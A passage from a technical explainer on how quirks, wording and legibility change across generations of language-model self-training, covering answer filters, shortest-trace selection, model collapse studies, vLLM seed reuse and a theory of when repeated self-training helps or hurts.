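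| 2.0 | 9.5% | 29.6% | 62.7% | 98.2% |

An answer filter alone therefore spreads the quirk slowly. With a factor of 1.1, the quirk would need about 31 generations to reach half of all traces. The factor also can't exceed 1/a₀, since a₁ is at most 100%. Once ordinary traces are correct 91% of the time, that limit is about 1.1. The factor can be much larger on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

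The filter also removes nonsense traces slowly when a model can guess the answer. Suppose good traces are correct 80% of the time and nonsense traces are no better than chance. With five options, nonsense traces pass the filter 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 times as often as good ones, and one generation cuts them from 5% of traces to 1.3%. On yes-or-no questions, the factor is 0.625, and one generation cuts them only to 3.2%.

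When the factor is exactly 1, p changes only through sampling noise. With 5,000 filtered traces, the frequency of a quirk found in 5% of traces would typically change by about 0.3 percentage points in one generation and about 1 point over ten generations.

A developer can change the factor by screening for the quirk. If the screen removes a share r of the quirky traces that pass the answer filter, the factor becomes

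(1 − r) · a₁/a₀

If a quirk grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, the screen has to remove more than 1 − 1/1.1, or 9.1%, of the quirky traces to make the quirk shrink. A poor screen can therefore be enough if the developer applies it in every generation. A screen that removes 50% of the quirky traces lowers the factor to 0.55, and a quirk at 5% then falls to 0.3% in five generations.

However, a screen that also removes clean traces loses some of this effect. If it removes 10% of the quirky traces and 5% of the clean ones, the factor is 1.1 × 0.90/0.95 = 1.04, and the quirk still grows. A screen also doesn't affect variants it can't recognise. For example, one that looks for Chinese characters would miss Chinese words spelled in the Latin alphabet, and those could keep spreading at the original rate.

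### Where the formula can mislead

This is a simplified model, and it rests on five assumptions:

- Each trace either has the quirk or lacks it.
- a₁ and a₀ stay the same from one generation to the next.
- The quirk is equally common on easy and hard questions.
- The developer samples traces at a temperature of 1 and doesn't exclude unlikely tokens.
- The next model reproduces the filtered data exactly.

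The third assumption matters when measuring the factor. Suppose a model rechecks its work more often on hard questions than on easy ones, and rechecking helps on both. The numbers below are invented, and half the questions in the set are easy and half are hard.

| Questions | Share of traces with a recheck | Accuracy with a recheck | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 90% | 80% |
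| Hard | 40% | 45% | 40% |

A recheck appears in 25% of the traces. Traces with a recheck are correct 54% of the time, compared with 64% for the others, because most of them come from hard questions. After the answer filter, only 22% of the remaining traces contain a recheck, so a developer might conclude that rechecks are becoming less common. But on both easy and hard questions, traces with a recheck are 1.125 times as likely to be correct as traces without one. A model that learns when to recheck would do so in 11% of its traces on easy questions and 43% on hard ones, or 27% overall. The developer therefore needs to compare the accuracy of traces with and without a recheck on the same questions.

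The fourth assumption fails in most real pipelines. ReST-EM, for example, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If a quirk depends on one choice between two tokens and has a probability of 5%, sampling at 0.7 puts it in only 1.5% of the training traces. This reduction easily outweighs an accuracy advantage of 1.1, so a rare quirk could disappear even if it helps the model.

In Zelikman and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, raising the sampling temperature to 0.5 or 0.7 produced more traces that reached the correct answer through faulty working. When the model was trained on these traces, its written working gradually became meaningless and it stopped improving. Singh and colleagues used 0.7 successfully, but with larger models and other tasks, so neither result establishes a temperature that is safe for all models and tasks.

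Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested the last two assumptions without an answer filter, so the factor is 1. A model trained on exact samples of its own text should not change on average. They had a small Qwen3 model answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on the answers, and repeated this for five rounds. The entropy of its answers, which measures how varied its word choices are, fell by 60% between the first set and the fifth.

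Most of the decline in entropy came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens. With one pass over exact samples, entropy stayed flat, although the researchers ran that version only once. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, so the size of the effect may differ for reasoning traces. But a common phrase could still spread the same way without making any answer more accurate.

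### Restarting and continuing

Fine-tuning usually copies a habit only partly, so it matters whether a developer restarts from the original model or continues from the latest one. If the next model imitated its data perfectly, it would pick up every quirk in the traces either way.

Suppose that training moves a quirk's log odds only halfway from the starting model's value to the value in the data. With a factor of 1.1 and continued training, the odds are multiplied by √1.1 in each generation, and a quirk at 5% reaches 7.8% after ten. With restarts, each generation begins again at 5%, and the quirk never gets above about 5.5%. Restarts also limit removal, so a screen with a factor of 0.55 could never push the quirk below 2.8%.

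Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found a similar pattern in models with a planted trait, such as superstitious optimism. They used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, with the previous model's responses as the favoured ones. The trait often grew when they continued training the latest model, but mostly did not when they restarted. Because they studied advice on everyday problems rather than reasoning traces, and preference training changes a model more than imitation does, their results support the direction of the calculation but not its numbers.

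STaR and ReST-EM both restart from the original model each round. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the previous round's weights on programming problems. Accuracy was similar on the kind of problem used in training, but restarting gave better accuracy on a different test. Some newer methods, including *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), carry the weights over from round to round instead. Restarting from a model that writes clean traces looks safer for readability because it limits how far a habit can build up.

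### Keeping only the shortest correct trace

Selecting for brevity can change a quirk's odds much faster than an answer filter does. Suppose a developer samples N correct traces for each question and keeps the shortest. If traces in clipped grammar are always shorter than full ones, the developer keeps a clipped trace whenever at least one of the N is clipped, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

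With p at 5% and N at 2, the share rises to 9.75%, so picking the shorter of two traces roughly doubles the odds. If the odds double in every generation, the share reaches about 63% after five generations. With N at 16, the share would reach 56% in one generation.

Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (February 2025) tested this kind of selection in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, with 16 samples per question. They ran one generation of self-training on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In a stronger version, they sampled another 16 traces per question with eight concise examples by GPT-4o in the prompt, and kept the shortest correct trace from the two sets combined. The table shows averages over the five models, with lengths in tokens.

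| Training data | GSM8K length | GSM8K accuracy | MATH length | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 242 | 78.1% | 480 | 46.4% |
| Shortest of 16 own traces | 214 | 77.1% | 433 | 47.6% |
| Shortest own traces, with concise examples | 153 | 75.9% | 364 | 47.4% |
| Concise traces written by GPT-4o | 156 | 76.4% | 400 | 40.4% |

The stronger version shortened traces by about 30% on average with little loss of accuracy. On MATH, it did much better than training on GPT-4o's traces, although its own traces were shorter. Munkhbat and colleagues suggest that a model keeps more of its ability when the training text resembles what it already writes. The models shortened their traces more on easy problems than on hard ones.

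In the published example, training shortened the trace without clipping its grammar. The problem is to find how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 of blue and half as much white. The original model wrote three numbered steps, repeated facts from the question and wrote out the total three times. The trained model solved the problem in a few complete sentences. Selection removed repetition, presumably because the model's short traces differed from its long ones mainly in how much they repeated.

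One generation is a poor guide to later ones, however. If one trace in 1,000 is clipped and the assumptions above hold, keeping the shortest of 16 traces raises the clipped share to 1.6% in the first generation, 23% in the second and 98% in the third. A developer who inspected 50 traces after the first generation would have about a 45% chance of seeing no clipped ones.

There is some evidence against such a rapid change. Munkhbat and colleagues also reproduced an older method that ran for four generations, took four samples per question in each, and scored traces by balancing length against usefulness. Its traces averaged 207 tokens on GSM8K, barely shorter than the 214 from one generation of the simple method. When they briefly tried repeating the simple method, traces got shorter and accuracy rose. They did not grade the legibility of any of these traces, so a developer who repeats the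 selection should check each generation for missing articles and verbs, which average length may not reveal.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

An answer filter keeps traces in which two errors cancel out. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, proposes a method called Verified Self-Improvement, which tries to remove these traces with four checks:

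1. The final answer matches the known answer.
2. A program finds simple equations in the trace and recalculates them. At least 80% have to be correct.
3. A named quantity doesn't change by more than half between distant steps without an explanation in between.
4. The numbers make sense for the problem, so a count of people can't be negative or fractional.

Zhang ran five generations of self-training on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, starting each one from the latest model. The model wrote eight traces for each of 7,473 grade-school problems. In the first generation, 78% of the traces had correct answers and 52% passed all four checks, so the extra checks removed about a third of the traces that checking answers alone would have kept.

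| Selection | GSM8K after 1 generation | After 3 | After 5 | MATH-500 after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Answer filter | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| All four checks | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 51.2% |

Before training, the model scored 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500. Accuracy levelled off after the second generation with the answer filter, but was still rising in the fifth with all four checks. Traces for the same problem also stayed more varied with the four checks than with the answer filter.

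Zhang attributes this improvement to sounder reasoning, but length may explain part of it. Training traces were capped at 1,536 tokens and test responses at 2,048. In Kalwar and colleagues' study, a closely related Qwen model averaged about 2,300 tokens on GSM8K and scored 94%. Zhang's model may have hit the token limit before finishing at first, then learned to finish within it. It would also learn this from training with the answer filter, so length can't explain the whole gap between the two methods. Zhang doesn't report trace lengths, so it is hard to say how much length does explain.

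None of the four checks measures readability. For the problem about a baker who has 50 rolls and sells them in full bags of six at $4 a bag, a model could write "teapot 6 × 8 = 48 直接 8 × 4 = 32", and the trace would pass because both equations are correct. Another model could write "50 ÷ 6 = 8, remainder 2. Check: 6 × 8 = 48. She earns 8 × 4 = 32 dollars." The program would calculate 50 ÷ 6 as 8.33 and mark the first equation wrong. It would then reject this clearer trace because only two of the three equations, less than the required 80%, would count as correct.

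The odds formula describes this too. Let v₁ and v₀ be the shares of correct-answer traces, with and without the quirk, that pass the extra checks. The factor becomes

(a₁ · v₁)/(a₀ · v₀)

Stray words that don't affect the equations leave v₁ equal to v₀, so the checks don't change how common those words are. The checks could even make a quirk more common if it keeps the program from recognising arithmetic, because a trace with no recognisable equation automatically passes the second check.

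Zhang's figures allow a rough test of that prediction. In the first generation, 21.7% of the correct-answer traces contained no recognisable equation. About 80% of the others passed the arithmetic check, so that check alone should raise the odds of an equation-free trace by about 25% per generation. Instead, the share of such traces fell to 11.6% by the fifth generation, while it hardly changed with the answer filter, ending at 20.9%.

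Equation-free traces may have failed the other checks more often, or training on many verified equations may have taught the model to write more of them. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The change probably helped readers, because explicit equations are easier to check, but one would have expected fewer equations from the arithmetic check alone.

A developer can find out which part of the loop is changing a quirk by counting it in each generation's raw traces, in the traces that pass the filter, and in the next model's raw traces on the same questions at the same temperature. Comparing the first two counts question by question shows the effect of selection. A difference between the last two comes from training, and a stricter filter may not fix it.

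## What happens over many generations

A quirk whose odds grow by a tenth per generation hardly matters after two generations but could become dominant after fifty. Few researchers have run self-training loops for long, though, and most of those who tracked wording used ordinary prose rather than reasoning traces. Prose has no correct answer to check, so their results show what repeated training does without an answer filter to remove bad text.

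### Model collapse and the reply to it

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that language models retrained on their own prose repeated phrases within ten generations. They called the general process model collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow from round to round and rare wording disappears first. If a phrase occurs in one text in 2,000, a sample of 2,000 texts has about a 37% chance of not containing it, and a model that exactly copies a sample without the phrase will never write it again.

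Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers can prevent collapse by keeping the original data and adding the generated text to it. Liu and Han explain in *Break Step* (2026) that errors then stay bounded no matter how long the loop runs.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n numbers drawn around the previous generation's estimate, and σ² is the variance of each number. If a developer keeps only the newest numbers, the variance of the estimate after g generations is g·σ²/n. If the developer keeps all of them, it is

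(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/g²)

After ten generations, the first variance has grown to 10 times its starting value and the second to only 1.55 times. The second never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

Neither group worked with reasoning traces. A developer who trains a model on its own traces may have no human-written traces to keep. In that case, the first model's traces are the nearest substitute.

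### Ten generations of prose

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, borrowed their approach from research on how languages change as people learn them from one another. They ran ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using ordinary prose. In each generation, the latest model continued 50,000 short prompts, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those continuations, so changes could pass to the next generation only through the text.

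The table shows how regular word forms became in three languages. The last row shows how closely similarity in sentence structure follows similarity in meaning. The last column shows results with a quality filter, where a larger model kept the 70% of passages that did best on question answering, consistency and summarisation.

| Measure | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Generation 10, quality filter |
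|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forms, English | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Regular forms, German | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Regular forms, Turkish | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Match of structure and meaning, English | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Rare irregular verbs changed first. By the third generation the models wrote "wringed" for "wrung", while the more common "went" mostly survived all ten generations. The models also lost whole types of sentence. Among 50 English constructions, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety and the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was John who left", which depend on context for their effect, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for plain grammatical patterns such as simple transitive sentences.

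The match between structure and meaning improved for three generations and then fell, so a developer who stopped after three would have seen only the improvement. Keeping a random 70% of the passages did not prevent the fall (0.33 at generation 10), so the quality filter must have worked because of which passages it kept, not because it reduced the amount of data.

Some of the lost variety probably came from the sampling and training settings. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with top-p sampling and trained on each text three times, and Sumit and colleagues had traced a similar loss in short answers to top-p sampling and repeated passes. Guo and colleagues also treat a fall in the Zipf exponent, from 1.07 to 0.82, as a sign of narrowing. The exponent measures how steeply word frequency drops from the most common word to the rarest. A lower value normally means a text uses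 its words more evenly, so this result is hard to interpret.

If reasoning traces change in the same way, their grammar might become more regular while unusual remarks disappear. The more regular grammar would raise legibility scores, but the scores might not reflect the lost remarks. That loss could matter a great deal for monitoring, because a remark such as "this looks like a test" is rare and depends on context. Nobody has tested whether such remarks disappear first.

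### Eight models and a reused random seed

In September 2026, Liu and Han showed that a sampling setting can make models collapse much faster than training alone does. They also used ordinary prose, having eight base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters continue the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. A simple filter kept 2,100 texts per generation, and they trained a fresh copy of each model on that model's own texts.

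The problem comes from how vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, handles a random seed. At every position it draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a developer gives a whole batch of prompts one seed, all of them get the same random numbers at the same position. A token with probability p and random number x then wins in a share of the texts equal to about

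w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

Suppose a token has a probability of 5% and draws a low random number, 0.05. It then appears at that position in about 39% of the texts instead of 5%. If training on those texts raises its probability to 20% and the developer reuses the seed, the token appears there in 82% of the next batch. A new random number would give it no such advantage on average.

Liu and Han tried four ways of setting the seeds. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations. Every run started at 0.98 or higher.

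| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for all prompts, reused every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One for all prompts, new every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| One per prompt, reused every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| One per prompt, new every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

With the shared, reused seed, the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts from the original StableLM-2-1.6B, then in 16, 577 and all 800 texts from successive generations. Seven of the eight models collapsed in this way. The phrase had also entered the model's weights, since 46% of the third-generation model's texts still opened with it when Liu and Han gave each prompt its own seed again.

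The filter could not detect this because it evaluated one text at a time. A legibility grader that scores each trace separately has the same limitation, so a developer should also count phrases that recur across traces for unrelated questions.

Some published cases of rapid collapse may have had the same cause. Liu and Han found that the code for one peer-reviewed experiment with Google's Gemma-2-27B shares seeds in this way. In one round of the experiment's released data, three quarters of the texts each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han did not check which other studies reused a seed, so seed reuse may or may not explain the early reports of repeated phrases.

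### Incoherent text with a high diversity score

Independent seeds prevented the rapid collapse, but five models still drifted slowly, and their texts grew longer and somewhat less predictable. The other three became incoherent within three generations. IBM's Granite-3.3-2B wrote jumbled words in the second generation and strings of brackets and punctuation in the third. Two Qwen models increasingly wrote lists of words and switched between languages.

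The table compares one of the slowly drifting models with the three that became incoherent. Diversity is again the share of four-word sequences that are unique. Perplexity is exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p), where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that an older model, GPT-2-large, assigns to each token.

| Model | Diversity, start | Diversity, generation 3 | Perplexity, start | Perplexity, generation 3 |
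|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 0.999 | 0.999 | 94 | 145 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.998 | 0.996 | 104 | 319 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.961 | 0.981 | 125 | 325 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.933 | 0.992 | 85 | 300 |

The diversity score did not reflect the damage because it rises with every sequence that has not occurred before. A string such as "lantern seventeen beneath quarterly" almost never occurs twice, so jumbled words score close to 1. Both Qwen models scored higher after they became incoherent. Perplexity did reflect the change because GPT-2 gives each word in a jumble a low probability.

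Perplexity can also miss worsening text. Granite's perplexity rose to 669 in the second generation and fell to 319 in the third, when the text was arguably worse, probably because repeated punctuation is easy to predict. Counting long runs of symbols worked better for this model. They appeared in 1% of the starting model's texts, then in 8%, 34% and 93% over the next three generations, so a developer could have seen the trend early. For the Qwen models, Emmons and colleagues' autorater would have caught the language switches.

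The cause of the incoherence is unknown. When sampling, Liu and Han penalized words that a text had already used, which pushes a model towards new words. If each generation learns from such text and then samples under the same penalties, its output could plausibly turn into word lists. Liu and Han didn't test other settings for these three models, and they ran most settings only once.

An answer filter would have removed much of this text if the jumble kept a model from reaching correct answers. It would not remove jumbled text after a finished solution, such as the punctuation that R1's students added when a reward pushed them to diverge.

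### Five generations of reasoning traces

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues did use reasoning traces in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025). They wanted to imitate what happens when people publish a model's successful answers and developers train the next model on them. A version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning attempted 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains: Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks), Rovers (directing robots on Mars), and Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid).

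A program checked each plan, and the researchers combined the correct traces with those of all earlier generations. For each task, they kept only the trace with the shortest plan, breaking ties by choosing the trace with the fewest tokens. The table gives the number of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The last column comes from runs that also kept failed attempts.

| Generation | Blocksworld | Rovers | Sokoban | Blocksworld, no selection |
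|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 41.0 | 32.6 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 109.6 | 131.0 | 58.0 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 132.0 | 201.0 | 72.6 | 82.0 |
| 3 | 148.6 | 206.6 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| 4 | 142.0 | 192.3 | 93.7 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 154.0 | 205.6 | 96.6 | 79.3 |

Selection nearly doubled the final Blocksworld score, although it left only 356 traces to train on instead of 4,017. The model improved a little even when it trained on its failed traces, perhaps because it got better at the required format. In further runs of up to ten generations, the researchers saw smaller gains and no sign of imminent collapse.

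The training and test tasks were the same, so the model may have memorised its solutions. But the fifth generation had seen correct solutions to 356 Blocksworld tasks and solved only 154, so it can't have memorised most of the solutions it saw. It may still have seen solutions to many of the 154 tasks it solved.

Reasoning traces became slightly shorter on average in Blocksworld and Sokoban and longer in Rovers, by around 2,000 tokens in each case. The selection rule counted tokens only to break ties, so it favored short traces much less than keeping the shortest of 16 would. These averages make a runaway change in length unlikely, but they don't measure wording, and Corrêa and colleagues did not grade the traces for legibility.

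A brief search found no study that scored the legibility of reasoning traces from one generation to the next. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) comes close, reporting legibility before and after training, scored with Emmons and colleagues' method. Training for correct answers alone produced the least legible traces, 2.1 points below the baseline, while training for faithfulness improved legibility by 1.5 points. The 2.1-point drop is small, and the comparison can't show whether ten rounds of training would lower legibility by twenty points or still only two.

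### Why early rounds can help and later ones hurt

Repeated self-training can first improve a model and then harm it, even without a filter. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) proves this for linear regression, a much simpler model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The models in the proof have more weights than training examples. The first learns from noisy data, and each later model learns from fresh inputs labelled by the previous one.

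With fewer examples than weights, each new model can recover only part of what the previous one knew. Errors that came from noise point in random directions, so each round removes much of them. A real pattern that is strong in the data loses less. For a single strong pattern, the error after round t is

E_t = r²s(1 − k^(t+1))² + V_t, with k = s/(s + τ)

V_t = V_(t−1)/(1 + τ) + (τr²/s) · k^(2(t+1))

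Here r² is the size of the true effect, s measures how prominent the pattern is in the inputs, and τ is the number of weights per example, minus 1. The first part of E_t grows as the model loses the pattern. The random error, V_t, starts at σ²/τ + τr²k²/s, where σ² is the noise in the original data. The table uses s = 25, τ = 1, r² = 1 and σ² = 4.

| Round | Pattern kept | Original noise left (variance) | Total error |
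|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 100% | 4.07 |
| 1 | 92% | 50% | 2.19 |
| 3 | 85% | 13% | 1.09 |
| 5 | 79% | 3% | 1.28 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 3.11 |

The best place to stop is round 3, when little noise remains to remove and forgetting begins to dominate. Only 20% of a weaker pattern, with s = 2, would be left by then. If the model has no more weights than examples, each new model copies the previous one exactly.

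Wu and colleagues found a similar curve when they repeatedly trained an image classifier on its own labels with moderate initial noise, but they did not test language models. The rise and fall in Guo and colleagues' structure measure resembles this curve, though the resemblance alone does not establish a connection.

"Noise" here means random variation, not whatever a reader would find odd. Repetition removes this variation and keeps what is consistent. If traces behave in a comparable way, a stray word that appears once would fade, while an opening that the model uses in most traces would survive along with the useful reasoning. A rare but useful check could also fade.

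### What decides whether a quirk fades or builds up

How far the model drifts depends heavily on whether the loop includes outside data. New questions alone don't provide it, because the current model still writes the answers, as in Wu and colleagues' setting. Keeping the original traces does provide it, though some drift remains. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) measure drift by how far the model's probabilities diverge from those of human language, and prove that fine-tuning on one fixed dataset can cause only a limited amount. Their limit doesn't cover a self-training loop as a whole, because the loop replaces its dataset in every generation.

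But suppose a share ε of the traces for each question always comes from the original dataset D₀. The data in generation g, D_g, then gives every trace at least ε times its original probability, so

KL(H ‖ D_g) ≤ KL(H ‖ D₀) + ln(1/ε)

where H is human language and KL measures divergence. With ε at 10%, the added drift is at most 2.3, however many generations the loop runs. Unfortunately, this guarantees much less than it seems to. A dataset with 10% original traces and 90% gibberish also satisfies it, so a developer still has to read the new traces. Corrêa and colleagues kept old traces, but a later trace with a shorter plan could replace an earlier one for the same task, so the original share could shrink.

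Selection removes only the faults it measures, as the odds model for the answer filter also implies. Corrêa and colleagues prove that training on a model's correct traces moves its weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Sullivan and Koller show that such a reward does not limit how far the trace can drift, though drift may not happen. The filter that worked in the prose experiment tested whether another model could use the text, so a developer might add a similar test of each trace to the answer filter.

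Restarting from the base model helps less than the earlier calculation might suggest, because that calculation assumed a growth factor of 1.1 and a reused seed can make a phrase spread far faster. The phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" reached every text even though each generation restarted from the base model. Liu and Han also compared restarting StableLM-2-1.6B with continuing from its latest weights, using independent seeds, and found no meaningful difference in diversity or perplexity after three generations. Corrêa and colleagues' results can't show whether restarting helps, because their main text describes continuing from the latest model and their appendix describes restarting. A restarted model also has the same starting weights as the model that wrote its data, and traits might pass through clean text when two models share starting weights.

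Independent sampling is the easiest condition to meet. A developer can compute a separate seed for each request from the generation number and the request's position in the list, which keeps the run repeatable. To check an existing dataset, the developer can count how many traces for different questions begin with the same three words. In five of Liu and Han's base models, 6% to 9% of texts shared an opening this way when generated with a shared seed, and at most 0.3% did with separate seeds. Traces often start with a stock phrase whatever the seed, so the developer would need to compare the count with one from a batch generated with separate seeds.

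At a temperature of 0.7, reusing the seed did not speed up the loss of diversity in the two models tested, so many trace pipelines are probably safe from that loop. They can still collect duplicates if a developer sends one question as 16 separate requests with the same seed. The requests then use the same random numbers and can return the same trace 16 times, leaving the filter nothing to choose between. Asking for 16 samples in a single request avoids this, because vLLM then gives each sample a different seed.
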